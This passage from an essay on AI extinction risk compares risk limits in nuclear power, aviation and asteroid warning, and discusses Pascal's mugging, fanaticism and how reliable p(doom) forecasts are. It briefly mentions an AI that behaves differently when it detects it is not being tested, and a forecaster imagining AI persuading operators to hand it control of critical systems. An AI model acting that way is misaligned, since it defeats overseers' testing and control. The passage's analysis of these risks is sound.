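| Hubinger's estimate, 10% over ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 |

The probability of extinction would have to be below 0.1 percent for the whole decade to come within the public limit. Even Jones's cautious assumption is ten times that. At his model's baseline, safety work returns 40 cents on the dollar, but a mine owner or chemical company this far above the limit would have to pay for it anyway.

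If each of America's 94 or so reactors only just met the NRC's benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be nearly a 1 percent chance each year of core damage at one of them. Hubinger thinks human extinction is about that likely in a given year. For new reactor designs, the NRC also aims to have the containment hold in at least nine out of ten accidents that damage the core.

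The conversion rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The danger probably isn't spread evenly across the decade, since more capable systems will arrive later, so the risk might be below the limit in the first years and much further above it in the last ones. HSE also wrote its limits for particular industrial activities, not for a worldwide industry with many competing companies. Most importantly, engineers estimate a reactor's risk from equipment records and accident models, whereas Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and Axios notes that a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But even if he is overstating the risk fiftyfold, it would still be twice the public limit.

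The UK Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) limit for accidents that kill many people can't sensibly be extended to human extinction. The limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year for an accident that kills 50 people. If the tolerable probability shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. Asteroids big enough to threaten human survival hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, so an AI catastrophe would have to be thousands of times less likely than such an impact. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid even for a burst dam.

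### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid watchers also set their threshold in advance, and in early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed it. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and some of its possible orbits led to a collision with the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January the probability of an impact was 1.2 percent.

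The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observatories and orbit modellers, had already agreed to issue a warning whenever an object more than about 10 metres wide had more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. It issued one for this asteroid on 29 January. The same day, the European Space Agency (ESA) told the public that the asteroid had an almost 99 percent chance of passing safely, but that the danger was high enough to activate two international response groups. IAWN would coordinate observations. The other group, which plans space missions, would not start considering spacecraft to deal with the asteroid unless the probability of impact stayed above 1 percent.

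The impact probability kept rising. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that it reached 3.1 percent on 18 February, up from 2.3 percent. That was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5 percent the next day and to 0.28 percent the day after that. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), issued on 24 February, put it at 0.004 percent.

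It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to triple and then collapse. If the places the asteroid might be on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. If better observations then rule out two-thirds of the line and the Earth lies on the part that is left, the chance rises to 3 percent, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Further observations shorten the line until it is clear whether the asteroid will hit, and 97 times out of 100 it will miss. When the probability peaked, ESA explained that the rise was an expected result of measuring the orbit better.

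The astronomers had said all along that the asteroid would probably miss, as MPR News (2025) noted at the start of its report on the all-clear. But they could not wait for certainty, because the asteroid was moving away from the Earth and would be too faint to see from April 2025 until 2028. A delay of a few weeks might have used up three of the seven or eight years available for deflecting it or planning an evacuation. The response mainly took telescope time and meetings, whereas launching a spacecraft over a 1.2 percent chance of impact would have been much harder to defend.

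The agencies had also prepared. Astronomers were far less organised in 2004, when the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly had an almost 3 percent chance of hitting Earth, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). By 2025 they had an agreed threshold, a list of people to notify and a first step cheap enough to take even when the probability was small. AI developers and governments could copy these, but not the telescopes, which were almost certain to settle within a few years whether 2024 YR4 would hit.

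### Precautions with risks of their own

The precautionary principle, in its mild form, is that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off protection against serious harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, contains a version of it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives its inspectors more exact conditions for invoking the principle. There must be good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal account, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the possibility is remote. The science must also be too uncertain for a cost-benefit calculation to rule out a protective measure with confidence. Advanced AI fits these conditions fairly easily.

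The stronger form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this rules out every option, because precautions create risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market spares patients its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a ban on one solvent that drives firms to a more dangerous one. Nuclear reactors may be the case where excessive precaution does the most harm. In 1980, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours it generates. They proposed that a reactor should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. If regulators had set a far stricter limit and driven utilities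 back to coal, the added pollution would have killed people.

Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can put probabilities on it, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. But he wants regulators to consider what the precaution costs and any catastrophic risk it creates. When they can estimate probabilities, he would have them compare expected losses, with some extra weight for the social upheaval that follows a disaster.

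These conditions matter for any proposal to slow AI down. Suppose a year's delay held up medical advances that would have saved a million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. People who believe estimates like Hubinger's will think the delay is clearly worthwhile. The choice is harder if a delay by careful developers lets a careless one take the lead. Extinction is then the worst case whether or not the careful developers slow down, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either course. They have to estimate which course makes extinction less likely, although maximin was supposed to work without such estimates.

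### Proposed limits for AI

Putting the burden of proof on developers requires less agreement about probabilities. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can reveal a dangerous ability in an AI system but can't reliably show that it has none, so nobody should presume a powerful system safe until its developer has shown that it is. Developers should do this by making a safety case, as aircraft and medical device companies do: a structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, that the risk stays within acceptable limits. Governments would set the limits and hold developers liable if their claims proved wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that this could work even among people who disagree about how capable AI will become, since a developer can easily make the case for a weak system.

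They did not propose a figure, and most later schemes haven't either. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but each company chooses its own. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers write their own criteria for accepting a risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do.

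Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung explained in 2024 why companies prefer thresholds based on a model's abilities. A limit on risk, such as a maximum rise in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage, is better grounded in principle but much harder to check. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities would create it, and act when a model has those abilities. They thought regulators ultimately had a better claim than companies to set the risk limits. Aviation works similarly, with many rules about duplicate hydraulics and wiring based on a limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

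In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark called for AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly capable system. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Other physicists doubted that anyone had ever calculated such a figure, but that threshold is thousands of times lower than the probability of catastrophe many AI researchers now give for their own field.

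### Where the comparison strains

Engineers can count how often reactor and aircraft parts fail. The FAA restricts its probabilities to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI system that might behave differently when it detects that it isn't being tested. Koessler and her co-authors are right that a numerical limit would be hard to enforce today, but regulators have worked without numbers before. For two decades, nuclear authorities required containment buildings and backup systems even though they had no way to calculate a reactor's overall risk. The FAA's ban on catastrophe from a single failure doesn't depend on a probability either. An equivalent rule for AI might be never to rely on a single safeguard, such as one monitoring program or one test before release, to prevent a disaster.

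Engineering organizations with plenty of data have also badly underestimated risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some working engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the crew. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Some of those reactors would never have met American rules, but the rate is still more than twice the NRC's benchmark.

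These errors are a reason to leave a wide margin below any limit. They also weaken the case for letting a company prove its systems safe without someone checking its work. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had not classed that malfunction as catastrophic, so the ban on single failures did not block the design, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Congress then told the FAA to demand clearer records of how systems can fail and how fast pilots must react, which the 2024 circular does. An AI company writing a safety case would face the same temptation to understate a hazard, and few people outside the company know enough to challenge it.

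Defenders of rapid AI development can also argue that advanced AI might cure diseases that nothing else will, whereas other plants could supply a reactor's electricity. HSE accepts that an activity's benefits can offset its risk. Electricity, for example, kills about one Briton in a million each year but saves many more by powering hospitals and heating homes. AI's benefits would have to be very large, though. HSE puts the background risk of death, from all causes and averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100 a year, which is roughly the annual risk implied by Hubinger's estimate. If he is right, the average person would be no safer over the coming decade even if AI abolished every other cause of death. On Jones's assumption, AI would have to cut ordinary deaths by a tenth over the same period to offset its own risk.

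The benefits would continue after the decade ended, so for someone who accepts Jones's figure they might well outweigh the risk. That would justify building the technology, but it would not excuse a developer from taking a precaution that leaves most of the benefits in place, because under HSE's scheme benefits make a risk tolerable only after the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

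## How small a probability can be before it should be ignored

Shulman and Thornley set aside the longtermist argument from future generations. That argument assigns so much total value to future lives that the probability of success hardly seems to matter, and the same reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice for almost any unlikely benefit.

### The size of the future

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity, because no later generation could exist. Longtermists build on this comparison. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney begins their case with the observation that the far future is very big. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue that recasts the longtermist argument as a robbery, estimates that about ten quadrillion people (10^16) could still come to exist if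 the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live on it at any one time.

Kosonen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), describes a donor called Shivani with $10,000 to give. Bednets against malaria save a life for a little over $4,000, so she can expect to save about 2.5 lives that way. She could also fund research on AI safety. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made what they considered cautious estimates: AI has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and $1 billion would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. On these figures, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and Shivani's $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. With ten quadrillion future people at stake, her gift saves a million lives on average.

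The conclusion hardly depends on the estimate. If her $10,000 changed the probability by only one in a quadrillion, it would still save ten lives on average, more than the bednets would. A fundraiser with a much worse project could make the same calculation.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this worry into a short dialogue, after a problem that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named in a 2007 blog post. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. It holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he has magical powers and will repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal wants to maximise his expected number of happy days, and he puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is

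(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the money, Pascal gives a good defence: he believes the larger promise much less than a smaller one. If he always gave a promise of N days a probability below 1 in N, his expected gain from paying would be less than the one day he would give up. He loses the argument when he settles on a single probability for "any promise". This defence is less useful against the longtermist, because the estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable comes from astronomers, not from the person asking for money.

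### A chain of small trades

Pascal acts on a thesis called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite good is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Wilkinson argues for this view, which most philosophers treat as absurd, without assuming that people should maximise expected value.

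One argument against ignoring small probabilities starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. Reducing that chance by another millionth of itself, in exchange for vastly more lives, seems better again. After about 13.8 million such trades, each of which seems an improvement, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. The argument needs only two assumptions. The first is that some increase in the number of lives saved can always make up for a tiny drop in probability. The second is transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

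Wilkinson admits that someone could reject the assumption about trades and consider that a small sacrifice. He objects more strongly to rejecting fanaticism because it feels wrong, since intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust the instinct that a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible. They are weaker support for fanaticism, because people who are wrong to ignore a 1 percent chance could still be right to ignore some smaller one.

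Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that there is no comfortable way out. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but it has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must do at least one of three things:

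- It can be reckless, and give up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a huge one. Such a theory also ranks the slightest chance of an infinite good above every finite good.
- It can be timid, and sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large improvement in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- It can abandon transitivity, so that a person may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

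Timidity has implausible consequences, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Now change the prize so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 percent. This is plainly an improvement. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, and later changes continue the pattern. After a thousand changes, the ticket has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who still prefers the original raffle, because 10 percent is slightly more than 9.9, has to say which of the thousand changes made the raffle worse.

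The usual explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit. How close the world is to that limit depends on everything in it, so good events in remote galaxies long ago could make it nearly worthless to lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today. This objection may not count against an upper limit in particular, however, because every view has some strange implication about distant galaxies. Kosonen reports that Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) found a conflict between the principle behind the objection and a more basic one. If distant events must never affect which local option is better, then improving the outcomes of a gamble while keeping the probabilities the same will not always improve the gamble.

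### Caution about risk

Risk aversion might seem to solve the problem, since a risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it as one of the four main challenges to expected utility theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative, which applies a risk function, r, to the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If r(p) = p², a 1 in 10,000 chance of a prize counts as only 1 in 100 million.

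A person with Buchak's kind of caution would need a prize 10,000 times bigger before accepting the mugger's gamble. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough prize would still persuade the person to accept, unless there is a limit on how valuable a prize can be.

The same caution favours prevention when the unlikely outcome is a disaster. With r(p) = p², a 99 percent chance that AI turns out well is weighted at 98.01 percent, which leaves a weight of 1.99 percent for the 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Because that weight is about twice the probability, lowering the chance of catastrophe is worth about twice as much as it would be without the weighting.

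The argument that caution favors preventing extinction assumes that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that a risk-averse longtermist should also worry about a long future full of misery. A sufficiently cautious longtermist would give that possibility so much weight that hastening extinction could look better than preventing it. This disturbing conclusion depends on giving full weight to people in the far future. Someone who mainly wants to keep today's population alive can be as cautious as they like without reaching it.

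### Ignoring everything below a threshold

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and later writers suggested where to draw the line. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and sensible people ignored it. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). His threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats fifty tails in a row as something that will not happen.

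Monton's case rests partly on the shortness of life. Maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because wins and losses average out. Nobody lives long enough for that to happen with bets like the one Pascal's mugger offers. A person who paid a different mugger every day for 80 years, each with an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, would have about a one in 340 billion chance of ever collecting. Wilkinson replies that the argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because many people make decisions that affect the world, and their bets can average out together.

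Any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a very low one leaves much of the problem unsolved. Kosonen notes that with Monton's threshold, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance can still outweigh any sure good if the prize is big enough. It is also unclear how narrowly to define the events the threshold applies to. The chance of extinction by asteroid between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055 is negligible, and someone could divide the whole risk of extinction into events that unlikely and ignore them all. Kosonen prefers to rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. She thinks near-term extinction would usually still count under this method, because both better and worse futures have appreciable chances.

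The most serious problem is that ignored risks add up. If each of n independent risks has probability p, the chance that at least one of them comes true is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The man in Buffon's own example ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day, but his chance of dying within ten years is about 31 percent, even if his daily risk never rises with age.

Suppose companies around the world make 10,000 risky deployments of AI systems a year, and each deployment has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Under Buffon's threshold, each company could ignore the risk of every deployment. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39 percent in the first year and 99.3 percent over ten years.

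Kosonen makes the same point about prevention with an example in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If all the operators fire, one of them will probably succeed, but if each operator ignores a chance that small, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

Monton's answer for a single person is to judge similar choices together and ignore a risk only when their combined probability is small. Kosonen extends this to groups, so that each operator asks whether all of them together have a real chance of stopping the asteroid. This preserves the threshold but raises new problems, such as deciding who belongs to the group. If intelligent aliens face similar asteroids, their choices would affect what people on Earth ought to do, which is odd. The change doesn't help the mugger, because he either has magical powers or does not, and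 the chance of a reward stays tiny however many people pay him.

*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from Rethink Priorities, makes a more modest argument for treating very small probabilities as zero. Its reason is that evidence is often too coarse to determine such probabilities, and someone who can't tell one in 10^20 from zero has little reason to base a decision on the difference. This answers Pascal's mugger without a fixed threshold, but it leaves open what to do about larger probabilities that are also uncertain.

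### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman met a similar difficulty in studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he argued that people who don't know how widely outcomes can vary should expect extreme ones more often. Suppose an analyst knows that a quantity follows a bell curve and knows its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the standard deviation from only ten observations, the chance that the next result is that far above the average is about 1 in 3,700. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail.

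Fat tails matter because they can make the expected loss infinite. If a disaster ten times as large is always twenty times less likely, each step up in size adds half as much expected loss as the step before, and the total settles at twice the first step's loss. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total keeps growing forever. Weitzman combined a fat tail with strong risk aversion, meaning that the harm from each further loss of income grows without limit as income approaches zero. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, is that the expected loss is infinite and cost-benefit analysis cannot give a sensible answer.

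William Nordhaus, who built some of the standard economic models of climate change, accepted the theorem but argued that it holds only under limited conditions on both uncertainty and risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). The condition on risk aversion is hard to believe. Someone who met it would give up nearly everything to avoid even a tiny chance of total ruin, but people accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the criticism, and in a later exchange with Nordhaus he moved the emphasis away from the theorem, writing that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

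The expected loss is finite if the worst possible loss is finite. A catastrophe can't kill more people than there are, so the total value of their lives limits the loss. The answer can still depend heavily on where the analyst sets that limit and how thick the tail is. Weitzman's basic idea therefore still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism, and an analyst who studies only the likely range of outcomes may leave out most of the expected loss. Jones's calculation for AI includes the extreme loss without needing a fat tail, because it assigns human extinction a 1 percent probability and values the loss directly.

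### How a high risk can lower the value of prevention

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the ethics of the longtermist argument, including expected value and the full weight of future lives, but questions how long the future is likely to be. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and humanity has the same probability, r, of going extinct in each century.

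The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, of surviving two centuries (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century that humanity survives gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

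(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 percent every century, humanity can expect to last five centuries, so halving this century's risk removes ten percentage points and gains half a century's worth of value. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it removes only one point, but humanity can expect to last fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. If people instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, their work is worth less when the risk is higher, because each point protects a shorter future.

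The result depends on the assumption that the danger never falls. Longtermists usually think it will, and that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" while it learns to manage powerful technology. Thorstad calculates how this changes the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 percent a century during the time of perils.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
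|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 v | 16 v | 160 v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 v | 2.8 v | 26.9 v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 v | 0.1 v | 0.1 v |

If the danger never ends, the same cut is worth 0.1 v. Astronomical value thus requires a short danger followed by very long safety, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect this. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on pollution. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create risks of its own. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad concludes that common errors in these calculations have inflated leading estimates of what prevention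 is worth.

Longtermists have a reasonable answer. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Someone who gives only a 10 percent chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two centuries of danger and a later risk of 0.01 percent, still gets an average of at least 16 v. That 10 percent is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Thorstad also leaves out the argument that matters most for AI, which is that well-controlled advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. He says that question needs more space than a paper allows.

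The model also weakens the claim that the benefits are astronomical more than it weakens the ordinary case for prevention. A century with a population of 11 billion and an 80-year lifespan is worth about 14 billion lives. If the total risk is 20 percent a century and never falls, Shivani's reduction of one in 10 billion cuts this century's risk by one part in 2 billion, which is worth about seven lives. That is still more than the 2.5 lives bednets would save, if the estimate of what her money achieves is roughly right.

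### Is 1 percent a small probability?

The probabilities in these arguments differ by many orders of magnitude.

| Probability | Roughly |
|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 1 in 10 |
| AI causes extinction in about a decade (Jones's assumption) | 1 in 100 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reduction in AI risk from $1 billion of safety spending (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate) | 1 in 100,000 |
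| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 |
| Reduction from Shivani's $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| The mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

A 1 percent risk is a hundred times Buffon's threshold and 20 trillion times Monton's. Nothing in the literature on fanaticism gives a reason to ignore such a risk, and someone who rejects fanaticism entirely can still insist on large precautions. Critics who call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging are mistaken if they mean that a 1 or 10 percent risk is too small to count. They may instead mean that the true probability is far lower, which is a separate claim about the evidence.

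But a donor's effect on that risk can be tiny. The effect of a billion-dollar programme would be below Buffon's threshold and just above Condorcet's, while the effect of Shivani's gift is far below both. The $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley costed would exceed both thresholds, since they expect it to cut the risk by at least 1 in 1,000.

Kosonen's treatment of groups is the best answer for small donors. Refusing to fund safety research because one gift is unlikely to matter is like refusing to fire at the asteroid. People routinely act on tiny individual chances, as when they vote or wear a seatbelt on a short drive. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this means people should make arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff. That is a fair limit, which would rule out ruining a country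 to reduce the risk by one in a million but would still allow a donor to give $10,000.

The gift may be justified even if we count only the 8 billion people now alive. Reducing the risk by one in 10 billion saves 0.8 of their lives on average, or one for every $12,500. Bednets save about three times as many lives per dollar, so Shivani might well prefer them, but $12,500 is far less than US agencies will pay to prevent one death. If the risk is 1 percent, as Jones assumes, and her money cuts it by the same fraction, the gift saves eight lives on average, which is more than bednets would save. Longtermism can therefore determine which charity a donor should choose, but a government that accepts these estimates can justify the spending without it. All of these comparisons depend on a guess about how much risk $10,000 removes, which nobody has measured.

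An AI company usually can't argue that its effect is small. If five companies contributed equally to a 1 percent risk, each would account for about 1 in 500, which is twenty times Buffon's threshold. The reasoning Jones described, that rivals will carry on anyway, may be right for one company acting alone, but if all five reason this way, the whole 1 percent risk remains.

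## The objection that the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Many sceptics object that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, not that the probability is too low to matter. They say that 10 percent, 1 percent and one in a million are all guesses, and that governments shouldn't base policy on guesses.

The fullest version of this case is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They reposted it in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, was influencing politics more than ever. They object to governments using estimates of extinction, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a long-running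 panel that forecasts AI's progress. Anyone may offer odds on a horse race without giving a reason, but a government that stops companies from releasing open AI models should explain its decision to the people who lose out. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from theory or from personal judgment.

### Past cases

Most estimates of risk come from counting. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that someone estimating the chance of Greece leaving the euro in 2015 could have looked at failed negotiations,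 countries withdrawing from treaties or forced changes of currency.

People have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these gives any information about whether companies will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

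Even a long record of past events can give unreliable probabilities for extreme ones. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks were rarer in a regular pattern. Extending that trend line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the number seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it over a further ten-million-fold range. If the line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

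### Theory

Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past catastrophes. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

Physicists did something similar in 1942, when they asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions could supply it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues for applying the same discipline to AI, and argues that once extinction enters a calculation, people rely on the size of the harm when they should rely on its probability.

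It's a good standard, but the physicists were studying a gas, and there are no equations for how AI companies, governments and AI systems will behave. The closest attempts assume that a system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much that is. They cover when such a system might arrive, but not whether anyone could control it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act on it.

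### Judgment

That leaves personal judgment. The most careful attempt to collect it was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two groups of participants: experts in fields such as AI and biology, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that there were 169 participants in total.

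The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while the 75th percentile among superforecasters was 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the written reasons for the forecasts and found the sort of speculation that anybody might offer. One forecaster imagined AI persuading the people who run critical systems to give it control. Another thought AI might leave the Earth alone because it would look for resources in space.

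The tournament changed few minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and had them work through the question together. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far toward the other. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects that the superforecasters are nearer the truth.

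The way the question is asked may affect the answers more than what the respondents know. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, researchers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. People who answer in percentages probably lean toward numbers between 1 and 100, and people who have just read about lightning probably give tiny odds. titotal notes that at least one of the two answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Specialists who have thought about the question for years would probably shift less than the public, but they also answer in percentages.

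### Can a good record vouch for a forecaster?

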